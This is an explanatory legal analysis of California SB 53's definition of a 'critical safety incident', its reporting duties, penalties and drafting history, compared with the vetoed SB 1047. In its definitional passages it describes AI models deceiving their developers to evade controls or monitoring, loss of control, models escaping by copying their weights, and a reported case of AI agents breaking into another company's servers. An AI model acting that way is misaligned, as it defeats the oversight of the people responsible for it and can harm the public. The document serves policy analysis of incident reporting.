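# California SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident

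## What the definition says and what it triggers

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a California law on the safety of AI models trained with the most computing power. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, which had its own definition of an incident. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Few of the many AI bills introduced in the states had addressed potentially catastrophic risks, and SB 53 was the first of those to become law (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025).

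One part of the law obliges the companies that build these models to tell the state when certain things go wrong. The law's term for such an event is "critical safety incident". Its definition takes up fewer than a hundred words of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in what is now section 22757.11(d) of the state's Business and Professions Code. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gets into a model's weights without authorization, alters them or copies them out, and the result is "death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Whoever holds a copy can run the model.
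- A "catastrophic risk", which has a long definition of its own, materializes and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test meant to bring out that behavior does not count.

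An event that meets any one of these alternatives, or limbs, is a critical safety incident. Stolen weights or loss of control qualifies if one person is injured, but not if it causes a billion dollars of damage and hurts nobody. The catastrophic-risk limb has much higher thresholds for harm. Only the deception limb requires no harm, though it does require evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely.

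The definition leaves out many incidents. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is physically harmed, the part of the definition that covers weights does not apply, however valuable the model is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

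SB 53 works mostly through disclosure, and incident reporting is one of several duties it creates. The biggest developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The term "critical safety incident" also appears in the rules for this framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents. Developers must publish a transparency report for each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the biggest developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. The law also protects employees who handle these risks from retaliation, under a slightly different incident definition in the Labor Code.

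The reasoning behind these provisions is that the state knows too little to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers may lock in bad policy if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The Legislature's findings put more weight on speed, calling timely incident reports essential if public authorities are to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A report that helps a legislator in two years may be of no use to an emergency agency today, and the tension between these two purposes shows in several of the details below.

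### Who must report

Whether a company has to report depends on what kind of AI model it has trained. The base category is the foundation model, which is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This includes the models behind general-purpose chatbots but not chess engines.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model because the two stages total 1.1 × 10^26.

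A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. An incident can therefore fall under the law before the model is fully trained or released. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates (companies that it controls, that control it, or that share an owner with it), had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that SB 53 and its counterparts elsewhere govern.

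The reporting duty covers every frontier developer, not only large ones. While the bill was pending, a California State Assembly committee analysis also described the duty as applying to "any frontier model developer". But the duty covers only incidents that involve the developer's frontier models, not its smaller ones.

Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. A company that found a way to reach the same capabilities with half the computation would fall outside the law. The Legislature partly anticipated this, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. It also required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January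 2027.

"Critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk" are not on the department's list. The department can only make recommendations to the Legislature, so changing the definition's four limbs takes a new statute. The state took a step toward one on 18 November 2026, when it recommended expanding incident reporting as part of a package announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that regulators can make rules directly under New York's similar law, the RAISE Act.

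### Catastrophic risk

The catastrophic-harm limb, the deception limb and most of the law's other duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". That definition has several parts, all of which must be met.

A catastrophic risk must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that comes from a frontier developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. Storage counts, so a model that sits unused on a company's servers can be a source of catastrophic risk, presumably because someone might steal it. Use also counts, so the definition covers models that the company runs internally and has never released.

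The developer's activity must be one that will "materially contribute" to either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model need not be the only cause, or even the main one.

Property includes both tangible and intangible property, so the destruction of valuable data could count toward the billion-dollar threshold. A fall in a company's share price cannot, because section 22757.16 provides that lost equity value is not damage to property. Without that rule, the threshold would be fairly easy to reach, since a large listed company can lose more than a billion dollars in market value when investors react badly to a security breach, even if the breach destroys nothing.

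The deaths or losses must also arise from a single incident. Twenty unrelated frauds of $60 million each total $1.2 billion, but they do not meet the threshold because the law does not add separate incidents together. Harm that builds up slowly across many users is excluded for the same reason.

Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision or intervention to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition compares the model's conduct to a human's because a model cannot itself be guilty of a crime.

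The definition covers crimes and cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but it sets no such condition for weapons. If someone asks a model how to culture a pathogen and follows its answers, the weapons clause applies even though that person is in charge. The cyberattack clause does not apply when someone closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid, however much damage the attack does.

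There are three exclusions. The first covers risk from information that a model outputs if anyone could find it, in substantially similar form, in a public source other than a foundation model, such as a chemistry textbook. A developer therefore cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, including military and intelligence uses. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion looks redundant because the main test already requires material contribution, but it probably reassures developers whose models are built into other companies' products.

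### From discovery to report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report goes to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to disasters.

Suppose an intruder copies a frontier model's weights in January. In March, somebody uses the copy to tamper with factory equipment, and a worker is hurt. The developer learns on 10 March that the injury happened and that the stolen copy was involved. On the plain wording, the theft alone was not a critical safety incident, because unauthorized access to weights counts only if it results in death or injury. It became one when the worker was hurt, and the developer must report it by 25 March. If the developer had never connected the injury with the stolen copy, it would not have discovered an incident and would not have to report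 one. The law does not explicitly require developers to look for incidents, although a large developer's framework has to describe how the company identifies them.

A report has four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list requires little information and leaves out root-cause analysis, corrective measures and any technical record. According to METR, companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting root causes, the chain of events and corrective measures. They also file updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved. In California, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. The item on qualifying reasons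 is still useful because the developer has to commit to a reading of the definition. The state also learns from the question about internal use whether the incident began with a model that the public may never have seen.

If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours of finding this out. The disclosure goes to an appropriate authority, which may be a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction and need not be Cal OES. The California Legislature made the 15-day rule "subject to" this one but did not specify whether the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report, so a careful developer would make both.

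The emergency rule applies only to critical safety incidents. Under the weights and loss-of-control limbs, an event becomes a critical safety incident only once somebody has died or been hurt. If a stolen model is about to injure people for the first time, SB 53 therefore does not require the company to report it under either the 15-day or the 24-hour deadline, unless the facts fit the deception limb. The emergency rule mostly covers the danger of further casualties after the first. Other laws may require the company to alert the authorities sooner, and any sensible company would do so anyway.

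California's 15-day reporting deadline is also longer than those in the laws that copied SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, give developers 72 hours to report an ordinary critical safety incident. New York applies a "reasonable belief" standard to its deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Developers that operate in all three states will presumably work to the shortest deadline, so California may get reports sooner than its law requires.

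Cal OES has built a secure online portal for these reports, which its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* provides through a link and a QR code. Developers use the portal to submit incident reports and periodic summaries of risk from internal use. Members of the public, such as hospitals, security researchers and ordinary users, can also use it to report what they think is a critical safety incident, but they don't have to. Cal OES must review developers' submissions and may review those from the public.

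The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold. Strictly speaking, there can be no such incidents. Three of the definition's four parts name a "frontier model", and the fourth, on catastrophic risk, depends on one through the definition of that term. The sensible reading is that the Legislature wants reports of events that would have qualified if the model had been a frontier model.

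Federal rules could one day replace the state procedure. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and complying with that standard counts as complying with SB 53's reporting section. The federal standard need not require any report to California. A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53.

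### What becomes of the reports

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which gives the public access to documents held by state and local agencies. The same exemption covers the summaries of internal-use risk and the reports that employees make under the whistleblower provisions. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any such limit on public access, and it did so by saying that publishing the reports' contents could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. This is clearly right for a report describing a weakness that others could still exploit. But the exemption has no expiry date, and the reason for keeping a report closed years after the developer has fixed the problem is less obvious.

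Cal OES or the Attorney General may still send the reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The exemption doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own account.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It will also not include tips from the public that the agency hasn't reviewed. Because so few companies train models at this scale, readers may well guess which one was involved if the report describes an incident in enough detail to inform lawmakers.

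How Cal OES should sort incoming reports is unsettled. Ziosi lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. The statute requires the agency to review developers' reports but does not specify what a review consists of or what should follow from one. This section of the statute gives Cal OES no power to order a developer to do anything.

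### The penalty

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to false statements about catastrophic risk, missing documents and breaches of the developer's own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so people injured by an unreported incident cannot.

The maximum fine for one violation is small for a large frontier developer, which by definition has more than $500 million in annual revenue. It amounts to less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. New York authorizes up to $3 million for repeat violations. The lawsuit may be more of a deterrent than the fine, because it would put an incident the company had kept quiet into a public court file.

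Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents under section 22757.13, but the penalty clause, section 22757.15, covers only large frontier developers. A company that has trained a model past 10^26 operations but took in $300 million last year must therefore report an incident within 15 days, yet the act sets no penalty if it doesn't. Such companies are probably rare, given what training at that scale costs, but a young laboratory with rich investors and few customers would fit the description. The Legislature wrote in its findings about sparing smaller companies "behind the frontier", but that doesn't explain the gap, because the law's own measure puts any company that has trained a frontier model at the frontier. The act does protect such a company's risk staff from retaliation if they tell the Attorney General that it broke the reporting rule, even though it provides no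 fine for that violation.

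## The definition in the vetoed bill, SB 1047

SB 1047, Wiener's bill from the year before SB 53, would have required AI developers to report "artificial intelligence safety incidents". It defined these incidents by risk, so an event could qualify without having injured anyone. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. No court or agency had to apply the definition, so the text is the main guide to its meaning.

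In the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an event was a safety incident if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by one of four means:

- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including controls on who can modify the model;
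- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The definition applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million in computing power, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced models in mid-2024 were trained with roughly a tenth of the 10^26 operations required.

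An event had to meet both parts of the definition. A model that deleted a user's files unprompted would have been acting autonomously, but lost files do not usually make a mass-casualty attack more likely, so the developer would normally have had nothing to report. Deliberately publishing a powerful model's weights might well have raised the risk of a critical harm, but the weights clause covered a release only if it was inadvertent.

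"Demonstrably" required evidence that the risk had increased but set no minimum, so even a small increase arguably counted if someone could show it. An earlier draft had used "materially increases" for autonomous behavior, which would have let a developer dismiss a small change. The bill didn't specify who had to show the increase or how. The developer would have made the first judgment, since it would usually be the only one with the facts at first.

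The four means overlapped. "Escape" of the weights presumably covered a model that copied itself to an outside server, which would also have been autonomous behavior. Unauthorized access was enough even if the intruder took nothing. The controls clause reached furthest into a company's internal affairs. If a filter that blocked questions about nerve agents failed for a weekend, that could have qualified as an incident even if nobody exploited it. Regulators may learn a good deal from such near misses about how safeguards fail.

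The clause on unauthorized use is the hardest to interpret. It is odd to speak of an increased risk of critical harm after someone has already used a model to cause one. The clause makes more sense if "to cause" describes the user's intent, in which case a failed attempt could also count.

### Critical harm

SB 1047 listed three specific kinds of critical harm and added a general clause. A harm counted only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, caused or materially enabled it.

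The first kind of harm in SB 1047 was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that resulted in mass casualties. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The third was mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A general clause covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

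The bill left "mass casualties" undefined. It would have adjusted the $500 million figure for inflation every year from 2026.

The general clause suited a technology whose dangers nobody could list in advance, but it made the incident definition harder to apply. Within three days, a developer whose controls had failed would have had to consider harms that the bill didn't name, decide whether any was as grave as the listed ones, and judge whether the failure had made such a harm more likely.

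The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. Nathan Calvin, writing on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that harm would still count if a model synthesized obscure virology papers well enough to help someone make and release a bioweapon, because an ordinary person could not do that with the papers alone. The bill also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm, and any harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

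### The 72-hour deadline

SB 1047 would have required a developer to report each incident to the California Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. Under the second trigger, a company could not have postponed its report until it had finished an investigation. Because that trigger depended on the facts the company had, the deadline would still have applied if the company refused to draw the obvious conclusion from its security logs.

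Three days is a short time to judge the probability of a catastrophe, and some early reports would surely have been false alarms, which the bill seems to have tolerated. It did not specify what a report had to contain, so a developer could have filed a brief notice while still finding out what had happened.

SB 1047's civil penalties for developers did not cover every failure to report a safety incident. They applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that hid a theft of model weights would often have escaped a penalty, because its failure to report came after the theft and did not cause it. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million, and it rose to 30 percent for later violations.

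In the final text, the conditions about harm applied only to the civil penalty. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction or a declaration that the developer had broken the law. The harm also did not have to be "critical", since a single injury was enough. Brookings, a think tank, therefore overstated the limit when it wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. It also reported that the AI developer Anthropic had requested the change.

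The bill had other ways to expose unreported incidents. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether each developer complied with the bill, including its reporting rule, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the audit. The bill would also have protected employees who told the Attorney General that their company had failed to report an incident.

### Copied weights and no injuries

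Suppose a developer's security staff discover that an intruder has copied the complete weights of a covered model. There is no sign that anyone has used the copy, and nobody has been hurt. This is clearly a theft of weights, but the question remains whether it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the model, without its safeguards, could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Someone who holds the weights can often train the safeguards away, so an unknown person may now have that help. The risk has risen, the test results are evidence of the increase, and the report is due by nine on Thursday. If the police arrest the intruder on Wednesday and recover the only stolen copy, the developer must still report, because SB 1047's definition did not depend on what happened after the theft. Under SB 53's provision on model weights,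 the theft alone would not count as a critical safety incident.

If tests had shown that the model could not help cause critical harm, or if the intruder got only encrypted files and no key, the developer could reasonably have concluded that there was no incident. A model still in training is a harder case. The bill required developers to assess a model's capacity for critical harm before using or releasing it, so an earlier intruder might have taken a model that nobody had fully assessed. The developer might then have argued that no increase in risk was demonstrable, although the theft of an untested model would still be a concern.

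It is also unclear whether developers would have had to report what happened to the copy afterwards. The bill classed an unmodified copy as a "derivative" of the model, and it required developers to report only incidents affecting the model or derivatives they controlled. A developer could have argued that it had to report the theft but not a later attack using the stolen copy.

### How the definition changed during 2024

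Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). Its definition of an incident already had four parts, but no general requirement that the event increase risk. Any theft of a covered model's weights was an incident. Autonomous behavior counted if it was "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested.

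The other two parts were connected to catastrophe through the term "hazardous capability", which meant a model's ability to enable one of a list of severe harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. One part covered the failure of controls meant to limit access to a hazardous capability, and the other covered unauthorized use of one.

| Version | When theft of weights counted | Who received the report |
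|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Always | Frontier Model Division |
| 16 April and 5 June | Unless the model had a limited duty exemption | Frontier Model Division |
| Amendments proposed for 18 June | If it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm | Frontier Model Division |
| 22 August and final text | If it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm | Attorney General |

The bill's 16 April version counted autonomous behavior as an incident only if it materially increased the risk of a hazardous capability being used. The parts of the definition on weights and controls no longer covered models with a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim this exemption if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or would come close to having one. The 5 June version kept this structure but slightly changed the test for the exemption.

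The bill gained its general link to critical harm later that month. For a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that inserted "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" at the start of the incident definition. *Bill Texts* (2024), a list from the legislative tracking service LegiScan, dates the next version of the bill to 20 June.

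The committee's staff explained the wider rewrite but not this insertion. They wanted the bill to describe the dangers of AI consistently in terms of critical harm, because earlier versions had alternated between that term and "hazardous capability". They also wanted to remove the limited duty exemption, partly because a developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22.

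Removing the exemption probably made it necessary to limit incidents in some new way. The exemption had kept harmless models out of the weights clause, and without it a developer would have had to report every theft of a covered model's weights. The new wording replaced the developer's advance judgment about the model with a judgment about each event.

In August, the recipient of incident reports changed from the Frontier Model Division to the Attorney General. The Division was to be a new state office, first in the Department of Technology and then, under the June amendments, in the Government Operations Agency. It was to publish the reports in anonymized form and issue guidance on which AI safety events might amount to a state of emergency. Wiener's August amendments removed the Division from the bill, and Calvin attributed its removal to worries about excessive institutional overhead.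 The California Legislature's text of 22 August names the Attorney General, but the switch probably came with the version of 19 August, four days after the date on Calvin's overview.

Developers would then have reported to the office that could sue them, which might have made them more cautious about borderline cases. The public would probably also have learned less. Calvin listed three duties that moved from the Division to the Government Operations Agency, and publishing incident reports was not among them. On the other hand, the final bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports from the Public Records Act without mentioning incident reports, though the act's general protection for investigative files might have covered some incident reports.

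### The debate and the veto

Incident reporting seems to have been a minor issue in 2024. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's objections, they were about the limited duty exemption and the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. The August concessions dealt mainly with penalties, the new state office, fine-tuning and the standard of care, and did not change the definition of an incident.

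Supporters argued for disclosure in more general terms. The committee's analysis opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that these companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They complained that the companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks, and the committee's staff presented SB 1047 as a way to strengthen those obligations. The analysis also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. This general warning about AI regulation is also a good argument for reporting a dangerous event before anyone is injured.

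Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons other than this definition. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarized them as concerns about which models the bill covered. In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for selecting models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

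In his veto message, Newsom did not object to the incident definition, the 72-hour deadline or incident reporting in general. His criticism of which models the bill covered applied indirectly to the definition, because every incident had to involve a covered model. Yet he later signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold.

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts, to propose a new policy framework. The group published its final report in June 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the new bill was meant to carry out the group's recommendations and was "much narrower than its predecessor". The veto message did not require a narrower definition of an incident.

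## How the definition was narrowed during 2025

SB 53 had no incident definition when Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, or when the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. It then dealt with whistleblowers at AI companies and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener added incident reporting in July, and his first version covered every theft of model weights, but the version that became law in September covers a theft only if somebody is hurt. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists four sets of Assembly amendments, dated 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September.

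### The California Report's advice

The working group that Newsom convened after his veto published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The group based its principles on "trust but verify" and did not endorse any particular bill (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025).

The group recommended a system for reporting "adverse events", meaning incidents that come to light after a model's release. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, a mix the group expected to produce the most evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the group's reasoning at length in its analysis of 16 July. Similar systems in other fields collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. A government that pools such reports can learn what companies already know about their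 products and work with them on fixes. The group also called a reporting system a first step toward judging regulation by data on its costs and benefits.

According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group also expected that adverse events would be hard to define clearly and that a government would need enough resources to monitor the reports.

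This advice did not specify how much harm an event must cause to count as an incident. A state that wants to learn from near misses has to include them in the definition, but a definition limited to injuries is easier to apply and gives a small staff fewer reports to read. Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both cited the report over the following months.

### The July drafts

Wiener's amendments of 8 July created the term "critical safety incident". A large developer would have had 15 days to report one to the Attorney General. The definition covered the same four kinds of incident as the enacted law, but described three of them more broadly. Loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", even if nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer outside a test counted even if this did not make a catastrophe more likely.

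There was a reasonable case for narrowing the weights clause somewhat. It had no condition about harm or risk, whereas the one in SB 1047 covered a theft only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It also covered smaller models, because a company that trained one model with more than 10^26 operations became a "large developer" and had to report incidents involving any of its foundation models. If an engineer had accessed the weights of an obsolete chatbot without permission, the company would have had 15 days to report it.

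The July text was already narrower than SB 1047 in other ways. It had no clause on failures of technical or administrative controls, and a model's acting on its own generally counted as a critical safety incident only if the model caused harm or deceived its developer.

Senator Scott Wiener's press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, gave examples of incidents. They included threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of control of a model, but not stolen model weights. Wiener called the bill a work in progress and promised to refine it with all stakeholders.

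The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter a week later. The committee approved it unanimously despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Committee staff had noticed that New York's RAISE Act, which had recently passed both houses, set a 72-hour deadline, and they asked whether 15 days was too slow and whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an imminent threat. Wiener kept the 15 days but agreed to add the 24-hour disclosure to the police or another suitable authority. The amendments also lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50.

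Wiener also accepted a fifth category of incident, which would have required a developer to report the first time a model reached a "dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" set in the developer's own safety protocol. Suppose a company set its threshold at a model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. The company would have had 15 days to tell the Attorney General after its tests first showed a model reaching that threshold, even if nothing had gone wrong and the model had never been released.

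The committee's staff had reason to think that such reports would come soon. They quoted OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and a similar early warning from Google about cyberattacks. But under the fifth part of the definition, a company could postpone its first report by setting its thresholds high.

### The September amendments

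According to the California Legislature's floor analysis of the 2 September text, incident reports still went to the Attorney General and contractors had whistleblower protection. The amendments of 5 September, eight days before the Senate's final vote, therefore seem to have changed both provisions. They were substantial enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee for another hearing on 11 September.

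For that hearing, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the ways the bill had narrowed since July. They wrote that "certain categories" of critical safety incident now covered only events that "actually result in harm", but did not specify which categories. Between the July and September texts, only the clause on model weights gained a harm requirement. The drafters kept its existing conditions and added "that results in death or bodily injury".

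The loss-of-control limb had required harm from the start. The drafters struck property damage from it, leaving death and bodily injury. They also added a condition to the deception limb, under which the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" but need not cause harm. They kept the wording of the catastrophic-risk limb and removed the fifth limb, although the staff did not list that removal.

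The drafters could have given the provision on model weights the same risk condition as the provision on deception. That condition would have excluded the theft of an obsolete chatbot's weights but still covered the theft of a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

The table compares the enacted definition with SB 1047's final text and with SB 53 as the committee amended it in July.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
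|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, escape or unauthorized access, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm | Any unauthorized access, modification or copying | Unauthorized access, modification or copying that results in death or bodily injury |
| Autonomous behavior or loss of control | Autonomous behavior that a user did not request, if it demonstrably increased the risk | Loss of control causing death, bodily injury or property damage | Loss of control causing death or bodily injury |
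| Failure of controls | Critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if it demonstrably increased the risk | No separate limb | No separate limb |
| Misuse | Unauthorized use to cause or materially enable critical harm, if it demonstrably increased the risk | Only if a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm | Same, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
| Deception | No separate clause | Deceiving the developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test for it | Same, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
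| Danger threshold | No separate clause | First time a model reaches a threshold set by the developer | No separate limb |
| Harm required | No | For catastrophic risk and loss of control | For every limb except deception |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Same as July |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour disclosure | Cal OES; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour disclosure |

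The September text also narrows the definition of catastrophic risk, which affects the catastrophic-risk and deception parts of the incident definition. Under the 8 July text, the harm could also arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct", and it was enough for a model to assist in a cyberattack. The drafters removed both provisions and added exclusions for publicly available information, lawful federal activity and lost equity value.

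Some changes expanded the reporting requirements. Under the July amendments, only companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue had to report incidents, and the September amendments removed that condition. Lawmakers also added a fourth item to the reports, stating whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.

The committee's analyses do not explain why Cal OES replaced the Attorney General. The staff's doubts in July about the Attorney General's ability to respond to an emergency may have been one reason. Another possible reason is that Cal OES already housed the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) described as the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work. Cost is a less likely reason. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, had estimated that its duties under the bill would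 require eight staff and $2 million a year, but the California Legislature's floor analysis of the 5 September text put Cal OES's possible costs in the low millions as well.

In both July and September, the committee's staff said the purpose of incident reporting was to identify and mitigate potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. The July definition served that purpose better. A first injury may still come well before a catastrophe, but if the state waits for an injury, it loses the warning that the theft would have given.

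### Who asked for the changes

The committee's staff described the narrowing as a response to opponents' concerns. At the September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before amending the bill. Adam Billen spoke for Encode, which sponsored the bill with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. He said the last amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and others, and were meant to answer good-faith concerns, add transparency duties for smaller developers and follow the working group's recommendations more closely. Neither man told the committee which words the administration had wanted.

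The Governor's reasons can be inferred only from more general statements. His 2024 veto message asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. When the working group's report came out, the California Governor's Office (2025) highlighted its advice on balancing transparency against security risks and on finding the right level of regulation. A narrower definition fits those aims, but they don't explain why the theft of a model should count only after an injury.

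In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations called the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability "vague and contradictory". They objected to the phrases "assist in a cyberattack" and "scheme or course of conduct", and neither phrase was in the September text. They also asked for exclusions covering public data, federal operations and harm to which a model had not materially contributed, and the September text has all three. The associations had also wanted to leave out blackmail and theft by deception, but the text still covers extortion and theft by false pretense.

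Critics of the incident reporting requirement mainly complained that a developer cannot know what happens to a model once other companies have modified it and are running it themselves. They wanted the bill to account for this and to set a flexible deadline, because a company may not have all the facts within 15 days. The September text lets a developer amend its report later, but it kept a fixed deadline and added no general exemption for models that others have modified.

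The associations repeated both requests in September and still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. But in the passages of their letter that the committee quoted, they no longer criticized the incident definition itself, so the new wording had probably satisfied them on that point.

The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade association, came closest to arguing for a harm requirement. It feared that companies would be liable for what a model might enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. The complaint was about catastrophic risk, and it is less persuasive for stolen weights because a theft has actually happened.

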